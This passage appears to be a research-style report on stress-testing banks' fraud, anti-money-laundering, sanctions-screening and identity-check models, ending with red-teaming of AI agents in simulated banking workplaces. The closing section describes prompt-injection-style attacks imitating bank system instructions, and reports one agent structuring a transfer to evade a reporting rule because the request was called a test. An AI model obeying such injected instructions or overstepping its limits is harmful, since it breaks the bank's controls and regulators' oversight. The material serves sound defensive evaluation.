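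Robust recall should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a model that flags everything has perfect robust recall. In *TabularBench*, adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data, raised TabNet's robust recall on phishing sites from 11% to 92%. But the retrained network also flagged about 59% of legitimate sites, a figure derived from its published precision and recall.

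*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for a single change that works on many records, and its tests include loan processing. Such a change is more like a tip that applicants share than an attack tailored to one person. *TabAttackBench* (2025) weighs an attack's success against how noticeable its changes are, which matters mainly for loan applications that a person will read.

### The same model under four protocols

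Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, asked how much a robustness result depends on the way the test handles rules. They used four public data sets:

- CCFD, the 2013 European card data
- IEEE-CIS, with 590,540 online payments, 3.5% fraudulent
- LCLD, with 1,340,968 Lending Club loans, 20% in default
- Sparkov, with 1,296,675 simulated card payments, 0.6% fraudulent

They trained a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from logistic regression, XGBoost and the network. For each data set they drew a 10% sample and kept a fifth of it for testing. They repeated everything with three random seeds, so the counts below are averages.

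The four protocols use the same model, budget and data. Protocol A attacks without any rules. Protocol B runs the same attack and then throws out the invalid records. Protocol C1 repairs the record after every round, and C2 also freezes the features the attacker cannot change. The table shows results for the neural network under CAPGD, with ten rounds and a budget of 0.1 per feature. A feasible success is a record that stays valid and changes the model's prediction.

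| Data set | PR-AUC, unaltered | PR-AUC, A | PR-AUC, C1 | PR-AUC, C2 | Feasible successes, B | Feasible successes, C1 | Feasible successes, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | – | – | 0.0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

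On the Lending Club loans, filtering out infeasible records after the attack left 3.7 successes, while building the rules into the attack produced 2,832.3 feasible ones. The test set had about 26,800 loans, so the same model failed on almost none of them in the first test and about one in ten in the second. The unconstrained attack rarely satisfied the instalment formula by chance, and the low count after filtering mostly reflected this. A real applicant's record satisfies the formula automatically because the lender calculates the instalment.

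Freezing the bureau features raised the count from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, presumably because it kept the altered records from breaking other rules. The published success rates imply that the attack changed about 2,830 predictions whether or not those features were frozen, so it could succeed without altering them. Under C1, about a quarter of those records broke some other rule, such as the limit on open accounts.

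The 2,832.3 still overstates what dishonest borrowers could gain, because it counts every changed prediction. The attack pushes each prediction away from the true outcome, so some of the successes are probably good borrowers whom the model now rejects. The PR-AUC figures suggest the same. With 20% of loans in default, a random ranking would score about 0.20 and a completely reversed one about 0.11, so at 0.105 the attack had reversed the ranking. The network was also weak before the attack, at 0.308. A bank repeating this test should alter only the bad loans and count only those that win approval.

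Freezing features had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, where it cut feasible successes from 93.7 to 4.3 and brought PR-AUC almost back to its original level. The attack had mostly relied on inputs that a fraudster cannot set directly. Zeng and colleagues conclude that validity and attacker capability are separate questions and that a test should report both. However, the 4.3 figure depends on a deliberately cautious list of mutable features and assumes that fraudsters cannot affect frozen features at all, although they can influence some running averages.

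The published formulas also imply that these attacks could never change a category. Each column in a category starts at 0 or 1 and can move by at most 0.1, so the original type is still the largest entry after every round, and the repair restores it. This means the simulated attacker couldn't switch to a different kind of shop, as a real card thief can. The low counts on Sparkov, 17.0 and 13.0, may therefore reflect the test's limits more than the model's robustness. Impossible mixtures of categories did cause much of the damage under protocol A, since PR-AUC rose from 0.005 to 0.440 once the test repaired them.

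The 2013 card data served as a control. Its anonymised components have no known rules, so protocols A and B gave identical results. The data was poorly suited to measuring anything else, because a test set of that size contains only about ten frauds. PR-AUC on unaltered payments had a standard deviation of 0.189 across the three seeds.

### Which model looks safest, and which defences help

Zeng and colleagues compared the three kinds of model using Square Attack, which works on trees. The top model changed with the protocol on two of the four data sets. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network did best without rules, with a PR-AUC of 0.109 against 0.037 for XGBoost, but after filtering, XGBoost came first with 0.548 and the network last with 0.432. On the Lending Club loans, XGBoost came first without rules, and the ensemble came first after filtering, by only 0.007. XGBoost came first under both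 protocols on the other two data sets.

A bank should be careful about choosing a model from either ranking. The network's PR-AUC after filtering was almost exactly its score on unaltered data (0.432 against 0.433 on IEEE-CIS, and 0.305 against 0.308 on Lending Club), so the filtered ranking mostly shows which model is best when nobody attacks. The unfiltered ranking includes impossible records. Because Square Attack didn't run with the rules built in, it is still unclear whether XGBoost or a neural network better resists a realistic attacker.

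A partial check with the HopSkipJump attack adds to the doubt about whether tree models are robust. On the 2013 card data, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump normally has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so larger changes may explain part of the gap. It was too slow to run in full, so the check covered only two seeds on IEEE-CIS, one on Lending Club and none on Sparkov.

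The defence results are for the neural network, with the ensemble for comparison. The table gives PR-AUC under attack, using protocol A for CCFD and protocol C2 for the other datasets.

| Data set | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
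| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. An attack that moves values by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes them near the limit, so clipping unsurprisingly didn't help. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it made the model worse, perhaps because unusually large values are a sign of fraud. The ensemble did well only on the card data with ten frauds per test.

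Adversarial training was the best defence on all three data sets with rules. However, the training examples came from CAPGD at the same strength as the test, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. Niewzwaag and colleagues measured this effect on Lending Club loans, altering only features such as income, debt ratio and card balances. One of their models, a transformer, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.905 on unaltered loans and 0.868 under a gradient attack. After training on a closely related attack, it scored 0.980 on the attacked loans.

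Disguised defaulters should not be easier to spot than honest ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that their attack shifts the features by a fixed amount, so the model learns to recognise the shift. Fraudsters won't all change their income by the same amount, so little of that gain would carry over to real applications. When the same features were corrupted at random, the retrained model scored 0.858, slightly worse than the 0.864 it scored without the extra training. The *FraudBench* result on Lending Club could partly reflect this effect, since the score of 0.316 under attack is higher than the undefended network's 0.308 on unaltered loans. A tester can check for this by training on one kind of attack and testing on another.

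There is also reason for some caution about the absolute scores from Niewzwaag and colleagues. Their models reached about 0.90 on unaltered Lending Club loans, while those in *TabularBench* reached about 0.72 on data from the same platform. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data leak the outcome into the inputs. If Niewzwaag and colleagues used such a version, their models could rely on the leaked information and would look less vulnerable to false incomes than a real lender's model.

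### Putting the budget in money

The change in income that a budget of 0.1 allows depends on how a study scales its data. Zeng and colleagues measure the budget in standard deviations, so 0.1 is roughly $6,000 of annual income if their sample resembles the one in the worked example. Niewzwaag and colleagues first rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is a tenth of the whole range. The highest income in their raw data is $8.7 million, so their simulated applicants could have overstated income by hundreds of thousands of dollars, depending on which extreme values the researchers removed.

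Neither unit reflects what a change costs the attacker. Overstating income by $6,000 might take one forged payslip, or nothing if the lender doesn't check, while changing a card balance takes money. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a stress test and suggest replacing it with a budget based on money and profit.

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) ran a similar test on 11,055 websites. It assigned a cost to each change to a site and searched for the lowest-cost set of changes that evaded the model. Logistic regression, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees all had an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.979, and all had a median evasion cost of 2. More than 80% of the lowest-cost evasions used the same three features.

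The paper also proves that if some share of bad cases can get through with a single change at the lowest cost, no choice of model can raise the cost of evasion for that share, as long as the features and their costs stay the same. This limit would also hold for a bank, so a lender with such cases would gain more from verifying stated income than from switching from XGBoost to a neural network. The phishing study used assumed scores for these costs, so a bank would have to estimate its own from case files and the price of forged documents.

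*FraudBench* also splits each data set at random, mixing earlier and later payments, so it can't show whether a model that resists attack this quarter will still do so next quarter. Each attack alters one record at a time, so it doesn't cover fraudsters who divide a theft among several payments, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

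## Testing money-laundering detection

Launderers put criminal money into the financial system, move it between accounts to hide its origin, and then spend or invest it. Testers therefore have to vary how payments are arranged across accounts and days, because altering one record at a time reveals little about whether a bank would detect the laundering.

Confirmed cases are also scarce, partly because nobody reports a well-laundered payment the way cardholders report stolen money. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at AI Sweden, Handelsbanken and Swedbank, warns that suspicious-activity reports often contain unverified suspicions rather than confirmed crimes, which makes them a poor standard for judging a model. The reports can also miss most schemes. Suppose 1,000 schemes run through a bank and it has reported 100 of them. A new model catches 90 of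 those and 50 of the other 900. Its recall is 90% when measured against the reports, but its true recall is 14%. The bank would also count the 50 new discoveries as false alarms. Testers avoid this problem by inserting their own schemes, since they know exactly which payments belong to those schemes.

### Rules, anomaly scores and payment networks

A rule raises an alert when a payment or account meets a written condition, such as an amount above a limit, so it catches only what its writer anticipated. An anomaly score measures how far an account's behaviour departs from normal. It needs no confirmed cases, but it also flags honest people with unusual finances. Supervised models learn from labelled cases and reproduce any gaps in the labels.

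*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* compared rules, supervised models and anomaly detectors on 1.43 million simulated transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering. Simple rules raised about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 of the laundering transactions, for a recall of 31% and a precision of 0.35%. LightGBM, a supervised boosted-tree model, raised 72 alerts and caught 64, for a recall of 4% and a precision of 89%. Because the alert volumes were so different, these figures don't show which method is better. When the anomaly detectors were limited to about one alert per 10,000 transactions, the supervised models beat all of them.

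None of these methods necessarily takes account of who paid whom. A graph neural network does. It treats accounts as points and payments as arrows between them, and gives each account a list of numbers, h, that it updates in rounds. A simplified version of one round is

h′ᵥ = F( (1 + ε)hᵥ + Σ φ(hᵤ + zₑ) )

The sum runs over every payment e into account v, u is the sender, and zₑ describes the payment's amount and time. The function φ replaces negative numbers with zero, ε is a learned weight, and F is a small neural network. A similar step passes information from receivers back to senders. After one round, an account's numbers reflect its direct counterparties, and after two, they also reflect the counterparties' counterparties. The network can therefore learn to detect an account that collects money from many people who were all paid by the same source, even if every payment is small.

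### Building the test

The tester first needs realistic background transactions. Östman and colleagues simulated 100,000 accounts at 12 banks over 16 weeks, using Swedish statistics on age and income, and had 1,850 of the accounts take part in laundering. The honest accounts also pay or collect from many people, as employers and clubs do, so these patterns alone aren't enough to identify a launderer.

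The tester then inserts schemes from known categories, such as money that fans out from one account, gathers into one, or travels in a loop. Insertion can leave traces. *AMLGENTEX* places honest patterns only where the planned network has room for them, but it inserts laundering patterns regardless, which creates links between accounts that had no connection. A detector could score well by spotting these new links. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by matching each role in a scheme to an account whose usual activity fits it, and rejecting schemes that don't fit. A simple check is to insert harmless patterns of the same shape by the same method and count how many raise alerts.

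Next, the tester varies the schemes within a budget. *TransXion* allows extra intermediaries, merged accounts, split flows and adjusted amounts or times. A real launderer making these changes would face fees, delays, the cost of accounts and the risk that a bank freezes the money. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models a launderer who learns from frozen accounts and whose payoff falls the further the scheme departs from the preferred one. In the model, the launderer takes the lowest score among frozen accounts as the detection threshold. Few launderers could do this, since banks don't reveal the scores, but many could notice which of their accounts weren't frozen.

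The results should cover the share of schemes caught, the delay before detection and the number of alerts. Counting transactions isn't enough. The 64 that LightGBM caught could belong to 64 schemes or to six. But the share of schemes caught can also flatter a bad detector, because a scheme with many transactions has many chances to trigger an alert by accident. If a detector flags a fraction q of all transactions at random, it hits a scheme of n transactions at least once with probability

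1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The rules in the Rwandan study flagged about 10.5% of transactions. At that rate, random alerts would flag at least one transaction in 67% of ten-transaction schemes. A fair test therefore compares the detector with random alerts at the same volume, and that volume should be one investigators can handle.

Testers should measure detection delay from a scheme's first criminal payment to its first alert, and they must include schemes that the detector never caught. Otherwise a model that catches only the most obvious schemes will look fast. The share of money moved before the alert is also useful, because an alert on day three does little good if the money left on day two.

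Some of the inserted schemes should be of types missing from the training data. Östman and colleagues trained detectors on eight weeks in which launderers used three patterns, then tested them on time windows that each extended further into a period with new patterns. Performance fell, recovered for a while and fell again. The new schemes started out resembling the old ones, so the detectors recognised the early stages but not the later ones. A tester who stopped at the recovery would have wrongly concluded that the detectors could handle the new patterns.

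### Attacks on graph-based detectors

Frankart, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg argue in *The Feature-Space Illusion* (2026) that most attack research wrongly assumes fraudsters can set a model's inputs directly. They studied fraud detection on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where a detector uses features computed from transactions, such as an account's average payment. A fraudster can change that average only by making more payments, which cost money and also change the account's total, its number of payments and its links to other accounts. The attacker must therefore find a set of valid transactions that would produce the features they want.

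The Luxembourg team built an attack that does this and tested it on seven graph neural networks, using 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 addresses. GATv2, which learns how much weight to give each neighbouring account, failed in 78.4% of attacks. The attacker needed to add only two or three transactions, and their cost was negligible compared with the proceeds. GraphSAGE, which combines information from a sample of neighbours, withstood 85.2% of attacks and also detected fraud well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905.

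A realistic attacker can still be a serious threat, and the choice of network matters a great deal. But the 78.4% figure probably overstates the danger to a bank, because the attack used the detector's gradients, which requires a copy of the model or something close to it. Anyone can also read the payment history of an Ethereum address, while bank customers see only their own payments.

The Luxembourg attack also covers rings of accounts and concentrates on the accounts most likely to expose the rest. Success rates for single accounts can overstate how often a whole ring escapes. If each of five accounts independently has a 90% chance of escaping detection, all five escape only 59% of the time.

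The closest comparison for bank payments is *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026), from Delft University of Technology. It used two simulated data sets from IBM, with 5.1 million and 6.9 million payments, of which 0.10% and 0.05% respectively were criminal. In its tests, the attacker could redirect criminal payments, but only to other accounts involved in laundering. The attacker could not change the senders, amounts or times, add payments, or alter honest ones, but knew the model, the payment network and which accounts were criminal.

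When the attacker redirected up to 5% of the criminal payments, PR-AUC fell by less than 5% on both data sets. Redirecting 50% cut it by up to a fifth, much more than redirecting the same number at random. For a second type of network, Multi-PNA, PR-AUC fell by about 3% on one data set but 24% on the other, so a result for one model and data set doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

The researchers also tried an attacker who could redirect anyone's payments to any account. Changing 10% of all payments then cut PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, and random changes alone cut it by 19% to 64%. On the smaller data set, 10% is roughly 86,000 payments in the test period, most of them between honest customers. The realistic attacker redirected about 800 at most. A bank that tested only against the unrealistic attacker would greatly overestimate the damage.

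Even the realistic attacker has too much power in one respect and too little in another. The simulation treats every criminal account as available to one launderer, 6,357 of them on the smaller data set, although real gangs control far fewer and don't share them freely. On the other hand, the attacker cannot open new accounts. Choi, Kim and Whang, in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, study attacks in which gangs inject new accounts into the network to camouflage their fraud. The Delft rules also don't require an account to hold the money it later sends. A bank repeating the test should check, for every account at every moment, that

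opening balance + money received − money sent ≥ 0

and that the money still ends up somewhere the launderer can use it.

Heijmans and colleagues also trained the model on attacked data. After this training, redirecting half of the criminal payments did about as much damage as random redirection had done to the original model, and PR-AUC without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. In the Luxembourg experiments, similar training improved some networks by up to 53.6% but worsened those that sample neighbours. So adversarial training is worth trying, but a bank has to test it on its own type of network.

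Chen and colleagues tried a broader set of changes. They edited only the criminal schemes in IBM's simulated data and left the background traffic unchanged. For some versions, they used a detector's scores to guide the edits. The table shows the average precision of a graph neural network and XGBoost on each version.

| Version of the schemes | Graph network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.376 |
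| Edited by a language model without guidance | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| Edited with guidance from a detector | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| Edited with guidance from a tree-based detector | 0.430 | – |

Unguided editing made the schemes easier for XGBoost to find, so variety alone doesn't make a test hard. The last row shows that edits guided by one type of detector can work against another. This seems to conflict with the Luxembourg finding that attacks transferred poorly between networks, and it weakens the hope, based on that finding, that combining several networks would help. The experiments used different data and let the attacker change different amounts of a scheme, which may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues also appear to have retrained the detectors on each version. If so, the table shows how hard the schemes are to learn, and a detector already trained without them could do worse.

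### Names in sanctions screening

Banks must also check customers and payments against lists of people and organisations under sanctions. Most systems use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are. The natural test is to vary the spelling of listed names and count how many still raise an alert.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run such tests on real firms. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, systems identified the right sanctioned party 90% of the time for exact names and 75% for variants such as minor spelling changes. Some failures occurred because systems had dropped or altered names when importing the sanctions list, before any matching. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) adds that limited testing had left some firms unable to easily detect variant names, including those with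 non-Latin characters.

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested the matching itself, using the UK and EU lists and 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of them sanctioned. Fuzzy matching found every exact name, but only 69% of Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling. Adding a language model's numerical representations of the names raised that to 74%. These are ordinary Turkish spellings, so someone who chose a spelling to avoid detection could presumably evade the matching more often. The detection rate for exact names was 100% here but 90% in the FCA's tests, which is a good reason to test the whole system, including the import of the list.

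Three language models then decided which alerts to dismiss. They sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to senior investigators, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that checked dates of birth. Huyut found an error in the test data that had made the models appear safe. For 21 sanctioned customers, a birth date meant to contain a small slip was so wrong that bank policy treated it as belonging to someone else. The rule correctly dismissed these customers, but the test counted the dismissals as misses. With these customers included, the models missed at most two percentage points more sanctioned people than the rule did. Without them, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and no model passed the safety test. Anyone inserting artificial cases should include a baseline that ought to make no mistakes, and investigate any it makes.

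The matching failed to raise an alert for 83 sanctioned customers, more than the 17 to 24 whom the models wrongly dismissed.

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve economists Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested language models on the matching task, using 2,756 pairs of organisation names and addresses with plausible variations written by a different model. Across a range of thresholds, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so the economists suggest using them only for uncertain cases. The study left out the names of individuals, where spelling varies most between alphabets. Deliberate evasion is also largely unmeasured, and *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public benchmark drawn from 293 data sets, explicitly excludes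 it.

### Missing schemes and missing accounts

Synthetic schemes have complete labels, which *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023), the paper behind the IBM data, calls essentially impossible with real payments. But they contain only what their designers thought of. Chen and colleagues' graph network had a nearly perfect average precision of 0.99 on SAML-D, the simulated data in the Rwandan study, but the same type of network scored 0.29 on their own *TransXion* data. The first score is probably high largely because of how SAML-D was simulated. The largest connected group on a typical day contains less than 0.1% of active accounts in SAML-D, compared with 89% in *TransXion*, so an inserted scheme may stand out in SAML-D simply because its accounts are connected. The lower score isn't necessarily closer to real-world performance, since Chen and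 colleagues set out to make detection hard.

Real data helps make the ordinary transactions in a test set realistic, but it helps less with the laundering schemes. The FCA's *Synthetic Data Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (2026) describes an artificial data set with embedded laundering patterns. A-Team Insight reports that this data set differs little from the anonymised data behind it, but that similarity can't show that the embedded schemes resemble those that banks miss. According to the law firm TLT, the FCA itself warns that firms still need real-world testing. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) takes its schemes from 24 real cases on Ethereum. Those schemes had already been uncovered, so this data also leaves out schemes that nobody has detected.

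A bank also sees only the payments that touch its own accounts. If a scheme uses four accounts chosen at random from 12 banks of equal size, the chance that one bank holds all four is 12 × (1/12)⁴, or 1 in 1,728. The Delft detector was tested with data from the whole simulated payment network, which is more information than any single bank would have. Östman and colleagues tested federated learning, in which banks train a shared model without exchanging customer records. Most models improved slightly as more banks joined, but they still performed much worse than models trained on all the banks' combined data.

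A tester can measure how much detection falls because the bank sees only part of the payment network. The tester first runs the test on the full simulated network, then deletes every payment the bank would not see, recomputes the model's inputs and runs the same schemes again. If the detector catches 70% of schemes with full data and 25% with only the bank's data, the bank should use the 25% figure when deciding on release. Better training would do little to catch schemes that leave almost no trace in the bank's records.

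## Testing identity checks and the AI agents that act on them

Some launderers who lose an account because of a bank's monitoring try to open another remotely under someone else's name. Among a bank's models, the one that checks identity comes closest to having a standard attack test before release. Independent laboratories use published standards to attack identity software with fake faces, and NIST limits how many fakes may get through. Some banks also let AI agents act on a customer's requests after the identity check. These agents have research benchmarks but no comparable standard.

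### From document to decision

A remote identity check matches the selfie to the document photograph and checks for a live person (the liveness check). Usually, software also looks for signs of forgery in the document and compares the printed details with the machine-readable strip. The check usually includes device signals too, such as whether the phone number recently moved to a new SIM card. The bank combines all of these results to make its decision.

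An attacker can introduce a false face at two points. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data with another image or video before the software analyses it. A liveness check that looks for paper edges or screen glare won't find them in an injected video. Injection also scales better. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* describe presentation attacks as mostly manual, while an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat the attack many times.

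Software can defend against injection by looking for signs that the data did not come from a real camera, or for faults in the face shown. It can also ask the applicant to make movements that are hard to predict, such as turning left and then right. Confirming that the data came from a real camera is difficult on a customer's own phone or laptop. Cameras could cryptographically sign what they record, but the experts don't expect this to become mandatory soon.

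### What the laboratories measure

Laboratories test for presentation attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard titled *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It defines two main error rates for a liveness check:

APCERₛ = attacks of kind s that the check takes for genuine / all attacks of kind s

BPCER = genuine attempts that the check takes for attacks / all genuine attempts

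A "kind" here means fakes made by the same method, such as masks of the same material. An ISO/IEC example shows why the laboratory should measure each kind separately. In the example, two systems are tested against ten kinds of fake. The first system stops every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second stops 85% of each kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth kind can defeat it every time. Results under the standard therefore also include, for attackers of a given ability, the error rate for the most successful kind, which is 100% for the first system and 15% for the second.

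A fake that passes the liveness check can still fail the face match. For the whole system, the standard uses the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attempts that the system accepts. Another measure adds the IAPAR to the share of genuine users refused. A system that refuses everyone has an IAPAR of zero but scores 100% on this combined measure.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only presentation attacks, which are made at the camera. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a European specification, covers injection attacks but not presentation attacks, so a supplier needs both tests. An international version with the same title was still a working draft at ISO/IEC in June 2026.

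An early ISO/IEC draft from 2025, based on the European text, describes three levels of evaluation. At level 1, a developer can declare that its own product conforms without anyone having to attack it. At level 2, a laboratory spends 25 person-days and uses at least ten kinds of fake and two methods of injecting them. Level 3 takes at least 30 days, with 15 kinds of fake and three injection methods. A bank told only that a product "meets the standard" should ask which level it met.

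The draft doesn't require laboratories to measure how often attacks succeed. If a laboratory gets one attack through and then repeats it, it has found an exploitable vulnerability, and it scores how difficult the attack was. The laboratory must measure what share of genuine users the product refuses, and the draft suggests that a rate above 15% could rule out a pass.

The tests leave some gaps between them:

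| Attack | Parts of the check it has to get past | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mask or photograph shown to the camera | Liveness, face match | ISO/IEC 30107-3 |
| Deepfake video injected behind the camera | Device signals, liveness, face match | CEN/TS 18099 |
| Forged document with the attacker's own photograph | Document check | Separate document tests |
| Stolen document of someone who looks similar | Face match | Ordinary face-matching tests |
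| Real customer opening an account for a criminal | None, since everything is genuine | None of these |

### NIST's limits

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025, volume SP 800-63A-4) require whoever runs the identity check to take several of these measures. NIST wrote the guidelines for US government services, but a bank can adopt them voluntarily.

| Error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Impostor accepted in a presentation attack (IAPAR) | Below 7% |
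| Face matcher takes one person for another | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face matcher fails to recognise the right person | 1 in 100 |
| Document check accepts a fraudulent document | 10% |
| Document check rejects a genuine document | 10% |
| Software misses injected or forged media | No limit, but the provider must measure it |

The 1 in 10,000 limit is much stricter than the 7% limit because it applies to undisguised people who happen to resemble someone else. Suppliers like to quote this kind of figure, but it is almost irrelevant to an attacker with a good mask, whom a compliant system could accept 700 times as often.

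Even a 7% success rate can be too high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a fake that fails once will often fail again, and a laboratory may already count several tries as one attack. But retries can still raise the risk, so a bank needs to know whether the test allowed them and to limit them in its own app.

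Someone who puts their own photograph on a forged document can pass the liveness check and the face match, because the face is real and matches the photograph. Only the document check is left, and the limit allows it to accept up to one forgery in ten. Multiplying the document and face limits to get 0.7% would understate the risk from this attacker. Other controls, such as comparing the details with official records, have to catch the forgeries that the document check misses. NIST also lets providers search for the same face under other names, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 searches. This could expose a gang member who opens a second account under another name, but not one who opens a first account.

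Identity checks wrongly reject some genuine applicants. If a document check rejects 10% of genuine documents and the face matcher independently fails on 1% of the remaining applicants, about 11% of genuine applicants fail at least one step. The biometric requirements set no separate limit on refusals by the liveness check, but they require that no demographic group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. This is partly a security measure, since an impostor could otherwise choose victims from the group whose faces the matcher confuses most often.

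NIST requires providers to have independent bodies test their face matching and attack detection "periodically", but sets no interval. It recommends, but does not require, independent testing of document checks and the use of red-teaming, in which hired testers attack the whole system. To counter injection, providers must try to confirm that media comes from a real camera, and must analyse all of it for signs of forgery. They must also test that analysis on available fakes and give the miss rates to clients who ask. A provider could miss half of the fakes and still comply if it recorded the figure. NIST acknowledges that liveness checks offer some protection against injection but cannot cover every case.

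### What a certificate proves

A product that passes a laboratory test has resisted one set of fakes, made by people with particular skills, in one version of the software. This is better evidence than most banks have for their credit or fraud models, because an outsider did the attacking, but it is weak evidence about any other fake. ISO/IEC warns that error rates for one set of fakes cannot be assumed to apply to another, and that two laboratories may get different results. It estimates that current materials allow tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint. Slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, and stored recordings often can't replace a new test, because some systems use extra sensors.

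Certificates for injection resistance can also become outdated even if the product doesn't change. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a laboratory gives each successful attack points for the time, expertise, equipment and access it required. Attacks that total 40 or more are rated "high" and don't count in a level 2 evaluation. Suppose an attack takes a team of specialists more than 25 days to develop and an expert up to 25 days to repeat. It scores 18 points for time and 11 for expertise. With 12 points from the other criteria, the total is 41, so the product can pass even though the attack works. A year later, a new tool lets a moderately skilled person develop the same attack within a week, and an amateur repeat it within a day. The attack now scores 6 for time and 2 for expertise, which lowers the total to 20, so the same product would have to stop it to pass at level 2.

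This example is invented, but according to the draft, an attack's level can vary over time. A test laboratory makes the same point in a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). It presents this as a strength of the method, since new tools lower the score without anyone rewriting the standard. The standard does stay current this way, but an old certificate still shows the old score. The laboratory began offering these tests in June 2026 and expects the international standard in 2027.

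Better tools can weaken a defence based on random challenges. If an app chooses among N equally likely sequences of head movements, a video prepared in advance matches with probability 1/N, which is 1% for a hundred sequences. A deepfake generated live can follow any sequence, so the app has to detect flaws in the picture. The 2025 draft describes live fakes as usually having many flaws. That was a fair reason for confidence in 2025, but it becomes less so as video generation improves.

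There is little good public evidence on how often deepfakes get past banks' identity checks. NIST judged in 2025 that generative tools were becoming more effective and easier to obtain, and that every type of remote identity check was vulnerable in some way, but this assessment does not provide a measured success rate. Biometric Update cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028, but the figure comes from a market report and buyer's guide that it co-produced. The forecast also counts replayed recordings and simulated phones, so it is a poor guide to deepfakes alone. Until better data exists, a bank's most useful evidence is its own test of the finished app with recent fakes, covering the app's retry limits and the staff who review doubtful cases.

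### Agents with access to accounts

After opening an account, a customer may deal with an AI agent, a language model that can call tools to read or change the bank's records. Similar agents review loan applications and money-laundering alerts. In their survey, Zeng and colleagues group attacks on such agents with deepfakes used against KYC checks, because both exploit a system in daily operation through what people show or tell it. The main US guidance on model risk does not cover generative and agentic AI, so banks have to devise their own tests.

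Many existing tests score only what the model writes. *CNFinBench* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models with questions on finance and compliance, and with 400 four-turn conversations in which someone tried to talk the model into helping with something harmful. Most models scored between 60 and 79 out of 100 for resisting. Such a test is reasonable for a chatbot that only gives information.

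Reading only an agent's replies is a poor way to test it. An agent could approve an excessive loan with one tool call and then explain that the bank doesn't allow excessive loans, and a grader who read only the explanation would pass it. Another agent might discuss a suspicious payment in alarming detail while correctly rejecting it. The bank's loss depends on the payment or approval, so a tester should compare the records before and after the conversation. The exception is a reply that reveals another customer's details, because the disclosure is itself the harm.

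### Attacks on financial agents in a sandbox

For *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated workplaces with databases that agents could change. The workplaces included loan approval, cross-border payments and KYC at a virtual-asset exchange. The researchers defined 107 vulnerabilities in them, based on real regulatory violations. For example, an agent might look up a loan limit of 500,000 and then approve more, or send a payment after the sanctions check has found a match.

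For each vulnerability, the researchers specified conditions that they could check. In simplified form, an attack succeeds if, at any step and for any condition c,

T(action, c) ∧ S(state, c) ∧ H(history, c)

T is true if the tool call violates the condition, S is true if the change in the records violates it, and H is true if the conversation meets the remaining criteria. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a suspicious sentence alone is not enough.

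The researchers tried eight techniques on each vulnerability, making 856 attacks in total. Some messages imitated instructions from the bank's own system, while others invoked a manager or an emergency. One agent refused to approve a loan of 1.5 million yuan for someone earning 15,000 a month, even though the request seemed to come from a colleague. In another case, an agent split a large transfer into smaller ones that avoided a reporting rule, because the message described the request as a test.

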